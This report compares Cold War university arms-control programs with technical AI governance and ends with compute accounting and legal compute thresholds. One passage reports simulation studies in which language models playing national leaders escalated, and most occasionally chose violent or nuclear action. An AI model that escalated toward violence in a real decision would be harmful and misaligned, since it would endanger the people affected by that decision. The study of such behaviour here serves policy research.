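# Technical AI governance as a successor to Cold War science-and-security research

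## What the Cold War science-and-security programs were

A science-and-security program is a university program in which natural scientists and policy scholars study weapons, arms control and security together. The best-known American ones date from the 1970s, when Cornell, Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and MIT each started a course, a research group or a center, most with help from the Ford Foundation. They mainly studied what nuclear weapons could do, whether anyone could defend against them, and whether a treaty limiting them could work. Technical AI governance is a much younger field that supplies technical analysis and tools for governing artificial intelligence. Whether it is a successor to the older programs depends first on what they were for.

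### Why governments needed outside scientists

From 1946 on, the United States held that an arms agreement was worthless without a way to check compliance, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first and settle the controls afterwards. By 1957, diplomats on both sides thought a ban on nuclear testing might be a small enough step to break the deadlock, but they could not say whether anyone would detect a small bomb set off underground.

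Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that President Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but then gave way. Press, a seismologist on the American delegation, says in *Scientific Aspects of the Nuclear Test* that the idea was to give the diplomats a scientific foundation to build on.

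In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva for thirty sessions and concluded that a workable control system was feasible. They had seismic measurements of only one underground explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). American tests that autumn supplied more, but when the seismologists met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new records meant. The Americans related an explosion's seismic magnitude M to its yield Y, in kilotons, by the formula M = 3.65 + log Y. The Soviet scientists left out the data for the smaller explosions, recalculated some magnitudes and arrived at M = 4.2 + 2/3 log Y.

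For a one-kiloton explosion the logarithm is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. That half-unit difference matters because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. A monitoring system would have to distinguish the explosion from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American estimate, but from only 3,000 by the final Soviet one. The two formulas agree at about 45 kilotons, so the dispute was about small explosions, which a cheating government would choose.

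Barth finds that the scientists filled the gaps in their knowledge along national lines. No Soviet expert defended the American seismograph, and no American attacked it. Positions within the American delegation were a little less partisan. Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who favored arms control, joined an opponent of the test ban in arguing that a bomb exploded in a large cavity might send out a signal up to 300 times weaker, a theory that badly hurt the case for the ban. The two governments never settled the matter, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground tests.

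This episode gives little support to the hope that science would settle politics, but it explains why a government wanted its own scientists and why it was better off if some were independent of the weapons agencies. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, both opposed steps toward a test ban, so a president who relied on them alone would have heard only one side.

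Missile defense raised the same difficulty in 1969, when the Senate had to decide whether to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel, a physicist who later co-founded the Princeton program, argues that an attacker can easily neutralize such a defense or, if that fails, overwhelm it with more warheads. He says the United States added thousands of warheads to its missiles to overwhelm the 64 interceptors that the Soviet Union eventually put around Moscow.

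The first half depends on physics, above all on whether a radar can tell a warhead from a decoy. Bethe had long doubted that it could. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reported in Time's *The ABM*, he called the components well designed and accepted short-range interceptors as protection for American missile sites, but criticized the role planned for the long-range interceptor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971) listed several former presidential science advisers among the opponents. The Federation was itself a campaigning body, but at least one senator also gave scientists' doubts as a reason for his own, citing in the Congressional Record "an impressive array of scientific skepticism."

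Treaties that capped the number of missiles also had to be verified, mostly by satellite. In Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, which covers 1976 and early 1977, Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who taught arms control there, explained why verification mattered so much. Some analysts believed that Soviet doctrine aimed at actually fighting a nuclear war. Lederberg thought that Americans had very limited tools, if any, for judging such a claim about intentions, but they could at least verify which weapons existed.

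### Why physicists took up the work

Some of the physicists who built the bomb, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, were already helping to design control schemes in 1946. The Vietnam War pushed the next generation toward policy work. Von Hippel taught at Stanford during those years, and several of his students later moved from physics into public policy. He takes no credit for their move, and told his interviewer at Columbia University that the war made the whole group question how they were going to spend their lives.

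He was slower to start. His grandfather had worked on the wartime bomb project, and he had grown up interested in nuclear policy. But he thought he had to become a famous physicist before anybody would listen, he says in Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA's Program on Science and Global Security celebrates 50 years* (2025). Then he met Harold Feiveson, a physicist who had worked at the State Department on the 1970 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1974 they started the Princeton program.

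The Vietnam War kept other people out of security work. Kennette Benedict, who ran the MacArthur Foundation's security grants from 1991 to 2005, recalls in *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* (Benedict, Platz and Schlater) that many young people had decided against international security because they were fed up with American policy. These accounts are memories from decades later, but they are broadly consistent. The war made government security work unattractive and criticism of it feel urgent, and physicists could criticize it from a university.

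### How the university programs began

Paul Doty was a Harvard biochemist who had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament and had friends among Soviet scientists. McGeorge Bundy had been a Harvard dean and then President Kennedy's national security adviser, and from 1966 he ran the Ford Foundation. Steven Miller, who later reconstructed the history of the Harvard center, says both men worried that the experts of the Second World War generation would soon be gone and that nobody was training the next arms control specialists.

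Before 1973, university teaching on arms control and international security depended on a few individuals. William Kaufmann had taught security at MIT in the 1960s, and Stanford had a large course by 1970. The Belfer Center's *Our History* somewhat overstates the gap when it says that Doty, who founded the center under another name, had noticed that universities offered no courses on the subject. The Ford Foundation responded by funding institutions. In 1973 it made grants to Harvard, MIT and Cornell, and at about the same time to Stanford, to train and support scholars and scientists who could give expert guidance on arms control. According to the MIT Security Studies Program's *History*, Bundy wanted the subject to have an independent institutional home.

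Harvard's Program for Science and International Affairs opened that year. *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, a 1982 article by Blinken, reports that Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, jokingly told the program's members to rebuild the country's intellectual capital on security, which he said he had exhausted himself. When the Ford Foundation endowed the program in 1977, The Harvard Crimson listed its purposes as research, policy assessment and teaching, and Doty said he hoped to train people to deal with international issues in their professional lives.

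Stanford's program began with an undergraduate course in 1970. Wolfgang Panofsky, who directed the university's particle accelerator laboratory, had invited the political scientist John Lewis to speak to his staff about Vietnam, and afterwards proposed that they teach students too. They organized the course with John Barton, a law professor. The founders recounted this at an anniversary party for Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (transcript, CISAC 2009). Lewis taught deterrence; Panofsky and another physicist, Sidney Drell, taught nuclear weapons; Barton taught nonproliferation; two historians taught Europe and NATO; and Lederberg taught chemical and biological warfare. Three hundred students came the first time. The group wrote a textbook that other universities also used, but Stanford did not formally establish a center until 1983.

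MIT's Defense and Arms Control Studies Program dates from 1976. Its first director, Jack Ruina, was an electrical engineer who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency and had testified alongside Bethe in 1969. In 1978 three scientists started a second program inside MIT's physics department. One of them, Kosta Tsipis, recalls in an account kept by MIT that it trained many students in nuclear arms control. The chemist Franklin Long founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, before the Ford money arrived. For its first project, physicists and political scientists worked together from open sources to study the American air war in Indochina.

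The programs shared a way of working, but their founders did not all have the same goals. Cornell deliberately kept the word "peace" in its program's title. The Princeton program has sought a world free of nuclear weapons, a goal well beyond arms control. In the 1970s, arms control mostly set rules for an arms race that continued. Michael Nacht, the Harvard center's associate director, told Blinken that hawks thought his colleagues dovish and doves thought them hawkish, and that this gave the center its credibility. The historian Martin Sherwin was less comfortable with such centers, and said some made too much of an effort to find "creative uses for nuclear weapons."

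### What a fellow did

A fellow was usually a graduate student, a recent PhD or a mid-career scientist who spent a year or more working on a problem of weapons policy. In 1982 Harvard's center had about two dozen scholars and professionals in residence and ran seminars, an undergraduate course and a quarterly journal, *International Security*. *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Defense & Arms Control Studies Program* (1993) describes weekly working groups in which MIT students and faculty reviewed each other's research, heard theses and planned new studies. One group did purely technical work on weapons; its papers included an assessment of submarine missiles fired on unusually low trajectories and an analysis of how American Patriot interceptors had performed against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Princeton's program was closer to an apprenticeship. It was mainly for physicists,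 who learned policy analysis by doing it with a senior researcher, according to Mian and von Hippel's *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons* (2023). Stanford ran a fellowship for established scientists, which Drell said would "restock the talent pool" of critics and consultants. Spangenburg's *How to Study Arms Control* reports that one Stanford fellow, a 38-year-old particle theorist, decided not to return to the field, and that about half the science fellows made a similar change.

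Many then went into government. According to Blinken, about 35 percent of Harvard's research fellows ended up in Washington, some on congressional staffs and others in departments such as Defense. One joined the staff of the Senate committee that in 1979 examined whether the United States could adequately verify Soviet compliance with the SALT II missile treaty.

The difference the research made is harder to judge. At the Stanford anniversary, a former fellow, Gloria Duffy, credited the center's work in the 1980s with laying the basis for the eventual cancellation of President Reagan's missile defense program. Such claims are common at anniversaries. Doty and Nacht, who had as much reason to boast, told Blinken that links between a university center and a particular policy are often difficult to identify. William Perry, a Stanford co-director who became Secretary of Defense, told the CISAC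 gathering that he had seen such a blend of political and physical scientists nowhere else in the world, but that the center still did not combine the disciplines well enough.

### Seven features to look for

The list below was compiled for this report from the founders' stated aims and the terms on which foundations later funded the programs.

1. An object that can be measured. There is something physical to count or detect, so that two governments which distrust each other can at least argue about the same number.
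2. Scientists doing their own technical analysis beside policy scholars. The scientists make the calculations themselves, and they work in the same program as the people who study politics, law and history.
3. Long-term outside money. A funder commits for years at a time, so that the staff can choose their questions and do not live from one government contract to the next.
4. Posts and training that renew the field. Students and fellows can enter the work, and enough of them find permanent jobs in it to teach the next group.
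5. Independence from the weapon builders. An analyst can publish a finding that a weapons laboratory, a contractor or the Defense Department dislikes, and keep both his job and his access to the facts.
6. Governments that ask for the advice. Officials or legislators have a decision to make and want an outside technical judgment before they make it.
7. Working contact with the rival's scientists. Researchers on both sides meet often enough to test each other's technical arguments, including in years when their governments barely talk.

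The older programs did not fully meet every item on the list. MIT's report for 1992–93, for instance, names among its sponsors a defense laboratory and the Department of Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons complex. The AI field should be judged by the standard those programs met, which was lower than the full list.

### The AI terms needed from here on

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers, using data to adjust them repeatedly until the model performs well. For the largest models, this takes many thousands of processors working together for weeks or months. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, are designed for training and running AI models. A data center is a building that houses the chips, their power supply and cooling, and the network that connects them. People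 in the field call computing resources "compute."

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at any given time, and only a few companies can afford to train them. The leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind). China also has strong developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. All of these are commercial companies, whereas governments owned the bombs and missiles that Doty's fellows studied.

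## What technical AI governance is, and what "successor" could mean

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) set out to map a subject people were already discussing. It defines technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI." Here "technical" covers the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" covers the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. The final version was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in April 2025.

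Most of the paper catalogs unsolved problems, which its 33 authors sort by capacity and target. A capacity is something a regulator, auditor or researcher needs to be able to do, and a target is the part of an AI system they need to do it to.

Technical AI governance involves six capacities. Assessment is the ability to evaluate an AI system and its effects on society. Access is the ability to use the system, look inside it and obtain data about it without an unacceptable loss of privacy. Verification means checking a developer's claims about a system, and security means protecting the system from theft, tampering and unauthorized use. Operationalization means turning a legal or ethical goal into a technical procedure or standard. Ecosystem monitoring means tracking how AI development and its effects change.

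The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment, which is the use of a finished system in the real world. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cut across all of them. The other capacities pair off with each target, and typical problems look like this:

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Find harmful material in a huge dataset | Tell a training run from other work on the same chips | Test reliably what a model can do | Measure the effects on users and society |
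| Access | Let outsiders study a dataset without exposing private information | Give researchers computing power | Let outside testers examine a model | Let researchers study records of use |
| Verification | Confirm which data trained a model | Confirm where a chip is and what it is running | Confirm that a model has the properties its developer claims | Confirm that AI generated an image |
| Security | Stop people extracting training data from a model | Make chips hard to tamper with | Prevent the theft of a model | Make a model hard to modify for harmful use |

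Much Cold War arms control research would fit the same grid. The seismologists in Geneva worked on verification, and Bethe's criticism of the long-range interceptor was an assessment.

### What the work is for

Reuel and colleagues see three uses for technical AI governance. It can identify a need for government action. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can warn of convincing fakes before they spread. It can inform a choice between policies, such as requiring companies to register their models or requiring them to disclose information, when the better option depends on technical details. It can also improve enforcement. If auditors could test a model reliably just by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, they could check a company's compliance without asking for the model itself.

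Bucknall (2025), in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, adds that information has to flow both ways between engineers and policymakers. His example is a compute threshold, an amount of computing power above which a rule applies to a model. Engineers can propose which computation should count toward the total. Policymakers then look at how many models each proposal would cover, realize that they wanted only a handful, and ask the engineers to revise the proposals.

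### The borders of the field

AI safety research tries to make AI systems behave better, and Reuel and colleagues count it as technical AI governance only when it supports governance. The rest of AI governance research belongs to politics, economics, law and philosophy. A lawyer may ask who should have the power to stop a training run, while a technical researcher asks whether anyone could detect one.

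Reuel and colleagues see a useful parallel to technical AI governance in finance, where banks use regulatory technology, or "RegTech," to comply with rules, and their supervisors use supervisory technology to monitor them. The parallel works best for enforcement tools, because financial supervisors already have detailed rules and the legal power to demand a bank's records, whereas people in AI governance are often still working out whether they need a rule and what they could measure.

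The definition is harder to apply to borderline cases, such as work on watermarks. A watermark is a signal in AI-generated text, images or sound that people cannot perceive but a detector program can. The detector belongs under verification. Bucknall remembers watermarking as "a massive thing" in policy circles a few years ago, although nobody was sure that a watermark could survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. Watermarks in text are especially hard to protect because anyone can reword the text. He also doubts that the purpose of watermarking was ever clear. An engineer who proves that a detector fails is also doing technical AI governance, because a legislator who is about to require watermarks needs to know that.

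Estimating how many AI chips smugglers have taken past American export controls counts as ecosystem monitoring, which includes mapping supply chains. Whether the estimate is technical depends on the method. One analyst might combine satellite images of data centers with a statistical model, and another might rely on customs records and conversations with traders. The traders might give the better number, but talking to them is closer to journalism than to engineering. Because the definition is based on academic discipline, one estimate can count as technical while another estimate of the same quantity does not, though the difference won't matter to an official who needs the number.

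A method that makes a model refuse harmful requests is ordinary safety research. But suppose a law let companies offer a model for download only if users could not easily remove its refusals. A method for making refusals hard to remove would then help companies comply and regulators enforce the law, and Reuel and colleagues list models that resist modification among their open problems. The same technique can therefore count as technical AI governance or not, depending on what someone wants it for. Seismology was similar. It was mainly a science of earthquakes until governments wanted to monitor a nuclear test ban, and the seismologists who went to Geneva were still earthquake scientists.

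### Three meanings of "successor"

Someone who calls technical AI governance a successor to the Cold War programs may be thinking of descent, function or form.

Descent means that the people, funders and institutions are the same, or that the older ones trained or founded the newer ones. The evidence would come from careers, grant records and organizational histories, and some exists. According to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia before he worked on chips. Builders of the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records a February meeting of more than 60 people from nuclear, security and AI policy.

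Single cases prove little, though, because any large field will contain a few people from almost anywhere. It is better to start with AI governance researchers and trace where they came from. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists about two dozen author affiliations, including Stanford and MIT but none of the older arms control programs. This is weak evidence against descent, since some authors name only their university and not a program within it.

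Technical AI governance would be a successor in function if it did for AI what Cold War science-and-security research did for earlier technologies, which was to give governments technical judgments they could not get from interested parties. Showing this would require decisions that depended on technical facts, outside experts who supplied those facts, and some sign that officials used them. It would not require that anyone in the field had ever worked on missiles.

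A successor in form would be the same kind of institution, a university program that brings together natural scientists and policy scholars, with lasting funding and enough posts to train their own replacements. Staff lists, budgets and appointments would show whether a program fits this description. An organization can descend from the older work without having this form, as the Federation of American Scientists does.

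Most of the seven features of the Cold War programs concern form, but two of them, a measurable object and a government that asks for advice, matter more for function. The claim that technical AI governance is a successor in function is the most demanding, because it implies that somebody ought to do this work even if nobody from the older programs is around to do it.

### The argument from function

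The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is dangerous and dual-use, meaning that the same technology serves peaceful and harmful purposes.
2. Governing it requires technical facts.
3. Those who hold the facts have an interest in what governments decide.
4. Therefore governments need technical experts who are independent of those who hold the facts.

With "nuclear weapons" in place of "AI," this is roughly why a president in 1958 and a senator in 1969 wanted outside scientists.

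People still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas in 1958 nobody doubted that nuclear weapons could kill millions. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought the catastrophic risks of AI were uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life, while those of nuclear weapons were comparatively well understood.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment on military uses of AI in which five language models played the leaders of imaginary nations while another model worked out the consequences of their moves. All five escalated early on, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Another study, with twelve newer models, gave similar results. Both studies were simulations, and even the newer models are now old.

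However, the argument does not require the danger to be certain, because uncertainty gives governments more reason to want someone who can estimate it. A bigger problem for the argument is that AI is "dual-use". Uranium has civilian uses too, but limits on missiles barely affected civilians, whereas a limit on training runs could hold back medical research along with weapons. An adviser on AI therefore has to estimate how much a restriction would harm the rest of society, which a physicist advising on missile limits could mostly ignore.

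The watermarking episode supports the claim that governing AI requires technical facts, but those facts often don't settle the decision. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example from early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures derived by seismologists. A better seismograph might have reduced the uncertainty, but President Kennedy would still have had to decide how much he could tolerate.

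Some kinds of governance seem to need fewer technical facts. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting suggested relying partly on existing corporate and tort law, under which people can sue a company that harms them. Even then, a court has to establish what caused the harm, and it will probably call technical witnesses.

The companies that build frontier models know the most about them and also earn money from them. Bucknall cites the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers score how much developers disclose. In the results he showed in 2025, developers averaged 89 percent for their models' capabilities, which help sell the product, but 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks and 15 percent for effects on the world.

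Bucknall offers a more innocent explanation for the lowest score, which is that the companies may have nothing to report because nobody has a good way to measure the effects. This works less well for the countermeasures, since a company presumably knows which ones it has taken. Both explanations are probably partly true. An inspector with legal powers can obtain facts that a company is hiding, but somebody has to do the research if the facts do not exist yet.

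Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion is limited, because experts who are independent of the companies may still be influenced by others. Bucknall names two ways for a government to get expertise. It can build its own, as several have done by founding AI safety institutes, or it can draw on outsiders. A government institute is independent of the companies but still answers to ministers, and Eisenhower faced opposition to a test ban from his own agencies. Outsiders have backers too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, paid for the Federation's meeting. The Geneva scientists split along national lines even though they had no commercial interest in missiles.

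So the argument supports having several groups of experts with different employers, but it gives no reason to put them in universities. Anyone who wants to bring back the old form needs a further argument, perhaps that universities are the best place to train new experts and publish unwelcome findings.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many people reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons altogether. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections: AI is useful throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the research, progress is fast and hard to predict, and people disagree about the risks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the breadth of AI's uses alone makes policy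 based on the analogy conceptually flawed.

The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at less than $50 billion, and current investment in AI data centers at more than $400 billion. The government paid for and directed the Manhattan Project, but companies are paying for most of the data centers, so officials have much less influence over what happens in them.

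Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, and Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, criticized the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes one of their objections, that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that people can use and improve. AI companies regularly release models to the public, and some let people download them. Controls on chips are much less effective once people have copies of a model.

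This is a strong objection to treating models like warheads. It is a weaker objection to technical advice, because a government might want advice on whether a company should release a model. Gibbons, who is critical of the analogy, still sees a useful similarity between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide alone to release a model that others may use to cause great harm.

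In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) also argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, a successor to the Cold War programs would spend less time on treaties and more on domestic law.

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, criticizes AI writers for conflating two kinds of nuclear verification. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from countries' civilian nuclear programs to weapons. In arms control, states check each other's compliance with an agreement, sometimes with intrusive inspections and sometimes entirely from a distance.

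The confusion matters because the best-known proposals are modeled on civilian nuclear agencies. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an IAEA for AI, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power plants. Neither agency checks whether two rivals are keeping an arms agreement, the problem that most of Doty's fellows and their colleagues elsewhere worked on.

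Daley has a different worry, that a lead in AI might become permanent. Some arms agreements rested on parity, since each side could destroy the other and both knew it. A government that expected to win permanently would have little reason to accept limits. He therefore calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic." Arms control scholars know how to reason about what an outsider can observe, how much access an inspector needs, what secrets that access exposes, and how much doubt a government can tolerate. That knowledge is useful even if the AI race follows a different logic. *Today's AI Threat*, on the website of CISAC, the Stanford center that grew out of the 1970 course, warns about the strategic half of the analogy, arguing that equating AI with a nuclear attack invites the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

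Another objection applies to technical AI governance whether or not it is compared to nuclear research. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for social or political problems. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems. For example, hardware that monitors the largest training runs could also let someone spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. Reuel and colleagues also say that solving every problem in their catalog would not solve AI governance. Nuclear history supports this view, since Panda and McKeon judge that domestic and international politics were the main obstacle to verification.

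Panda and McKeon nevertheless want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. The Geneva talks are a good argument for this, because the politicians were ready before the seismologists had enough data.

Hatz gives the most general reply to the critics, arguing that even a loose comparison can be useful because nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, warnings about what failed, and examples of bold proposals that serious people once considered. One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. An AI agreement that froze one country's advantage could fail for the same reason.

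This is a convincing defense of reading nuclear history, but it is a little too easy as a defense of the analogy, because differences between the two technologies count in the analogy's favor as much as similarities do. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage enough with a nuclear case, which excluded critics who simply dismiss the comparison.

The question of succession depends on comparing two groups of advisers, who may do much the same work even if an AI model is very unlike a bomb. The differences between the technologies matter where they change that work. Private ownership makes the facts harder to get, and rapid progress means a sound technical judgment may be out of date before a treaty is signed.

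### What arms control could teach AI researchers

Fujimoto and Benz accept many of these differences and still want AI researchers to learn from arms control. Their June 2026 position paper, written for one of the main machine learning conferences, covers only military AI. They chose the nuclear precedent because the stakes are comparable, because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers building checks that both could trust, and because AI researchers already have some intuitions about deterrence. The last reason makes the precedent convenient to use but doesn't show that it fits.

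Fujimoto and Benz's best example of what AI lacks comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts on both sides could agree on what the measurement meant. Inspectors have no comparable way to establish that an AI model will never make a catastrophic decision. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to get closer to one, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods are mature enough to convince everyone in the field, let alone a rival government.

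They also raise a less encouraging precedent than the nuclear one. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation. In biology, as in AI, private companies as well as governments do the research, laboratories around the world have the necessary skills, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify. Biologists' failure to get verification might therefore be a closer Cold War parallel, and more useful to study, than physicists' success.

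Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a Department of Energy lab, so they are closer to the weapons establishment than most of the Princeton physicists were. They want AI researchers and arms control experts to meet regularly, and point to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. They suggest compute as a technical starting point because it can be counted. They hypothesize that danger rises with computing power more reliably in military AI than in AI generally, but they have not tested this and propose that others do.

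## Compute accounting: counting the computing power behind AI

An inspector could count compute more easily than any other part of AI development. Anyone who obtains a finished model, its training data or a new training method can copy it, but computation has to run on chips, which are expensive physical objects that few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, describe a narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

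*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives regulators further reasons to count compute. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, but can test the model only once it exists. A cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. The figure also rises with cost, so a rule based on it mostly spares small companies. Above all, more compute has usually meant a more capable model. Researchers have found "scaling laws," by which a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as training compute increases, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable.

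### How much computing, and what kind

Heim, Fist and colleagues introduced the term "compute accounting" in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), while examining what cloud companies could tell a regulator about their customers. It means estimating how much compute a customer's work has used. They distinguish it from workload classification, which means identifying the kind of work. A customer who rents 10,000 chips for 90 days might train one large model, run dozens of small experiments or answer the public's questions with a finished model, and the accounts could show the same total in each case.

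The total is useful even without the classification because it sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. If a customer used 10^24 operations in a year, no training run on those machines that year can have used 10^25. A provider could use this limit to rule out nearly all its customers, since very few rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

The simplest way for a cloud provider to estimate a customer's computing use is from billing records, which show how many chips the customer had and for how long. The provider multiplies these figures by the chips' advertised speed and by an assumed share of that speed that was actually used. For a better estimate, it can measure activity on the chips, traffic between them or the electricity they draw, although power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. Customers would find it hard to falsify the billing data because the provider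 compiles it. But many frontier developers own their data centers or have close ties to a cloud company, and then whoever compiles the data has an interest in the result.

Classification is less reliable. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which software distinguished ten AI model designs with 95 percent accuracy, using only technical data from the machines. Researchers in such experiments mostly ran the test workloads themselves, in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center, and nobody tried to disguise the workloads. Even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

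### Two estimates of the same training run

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

One way to estimate a training run starts from the model:

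C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and D is the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in the training data). For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, multiplying by it and adding the result to a running sum. It then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so P must be the number used per token.

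The other way starts from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, U is utilization (the share of that peak the chips reach), and L is the length of the run in seconds. Utilization is often well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the first formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, at 40 percent utilization, the chips would together perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would pass 10^25 FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and reach 3.1 × 10^25 in 90 days.

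The estimates differ by about 13 percent. A gap of this size does not imply deception, since the chips may have repeated some work after a fault and the utilization figure is itself an estimate. But if a developer used these chips for 90 days and declared a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the gap would be much larger, and the developer would have to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

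The hardware estimate depends on the peak speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues calculate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 34 percent utilization, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. Nvidia advertises nearly 10^15 for the fastest H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and with that figure about 38,000 chips would be enough. An agreement that capped the number of chips would have to specify the peak speed it was based on.

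Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. Among the small models the European Commission (2025) uses to illustrate the first formula, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold makes such an estimate the basis for a legal duty. By December 2026, thresholds were in force in the European Union and California, and New York's was weeks from taking effect.

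| Rule | Threshold | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, images or video | Compute that directly changes the model's parameters | In force |
| EU, model with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | All training, including fine-tuning, and the generation of private training data | In force |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 operations | The original training run and later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
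| New York, frontier model | 10^26 operations | The original training run and later fine-tuning | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Training | Revoked on January 20, 2025 |

The lower European threshold comes from Commission guidance, summarized in SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). The higher one, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. A developer whose model passes it must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) dates the start of enforcement to August 2, 2026. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models already on the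 market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

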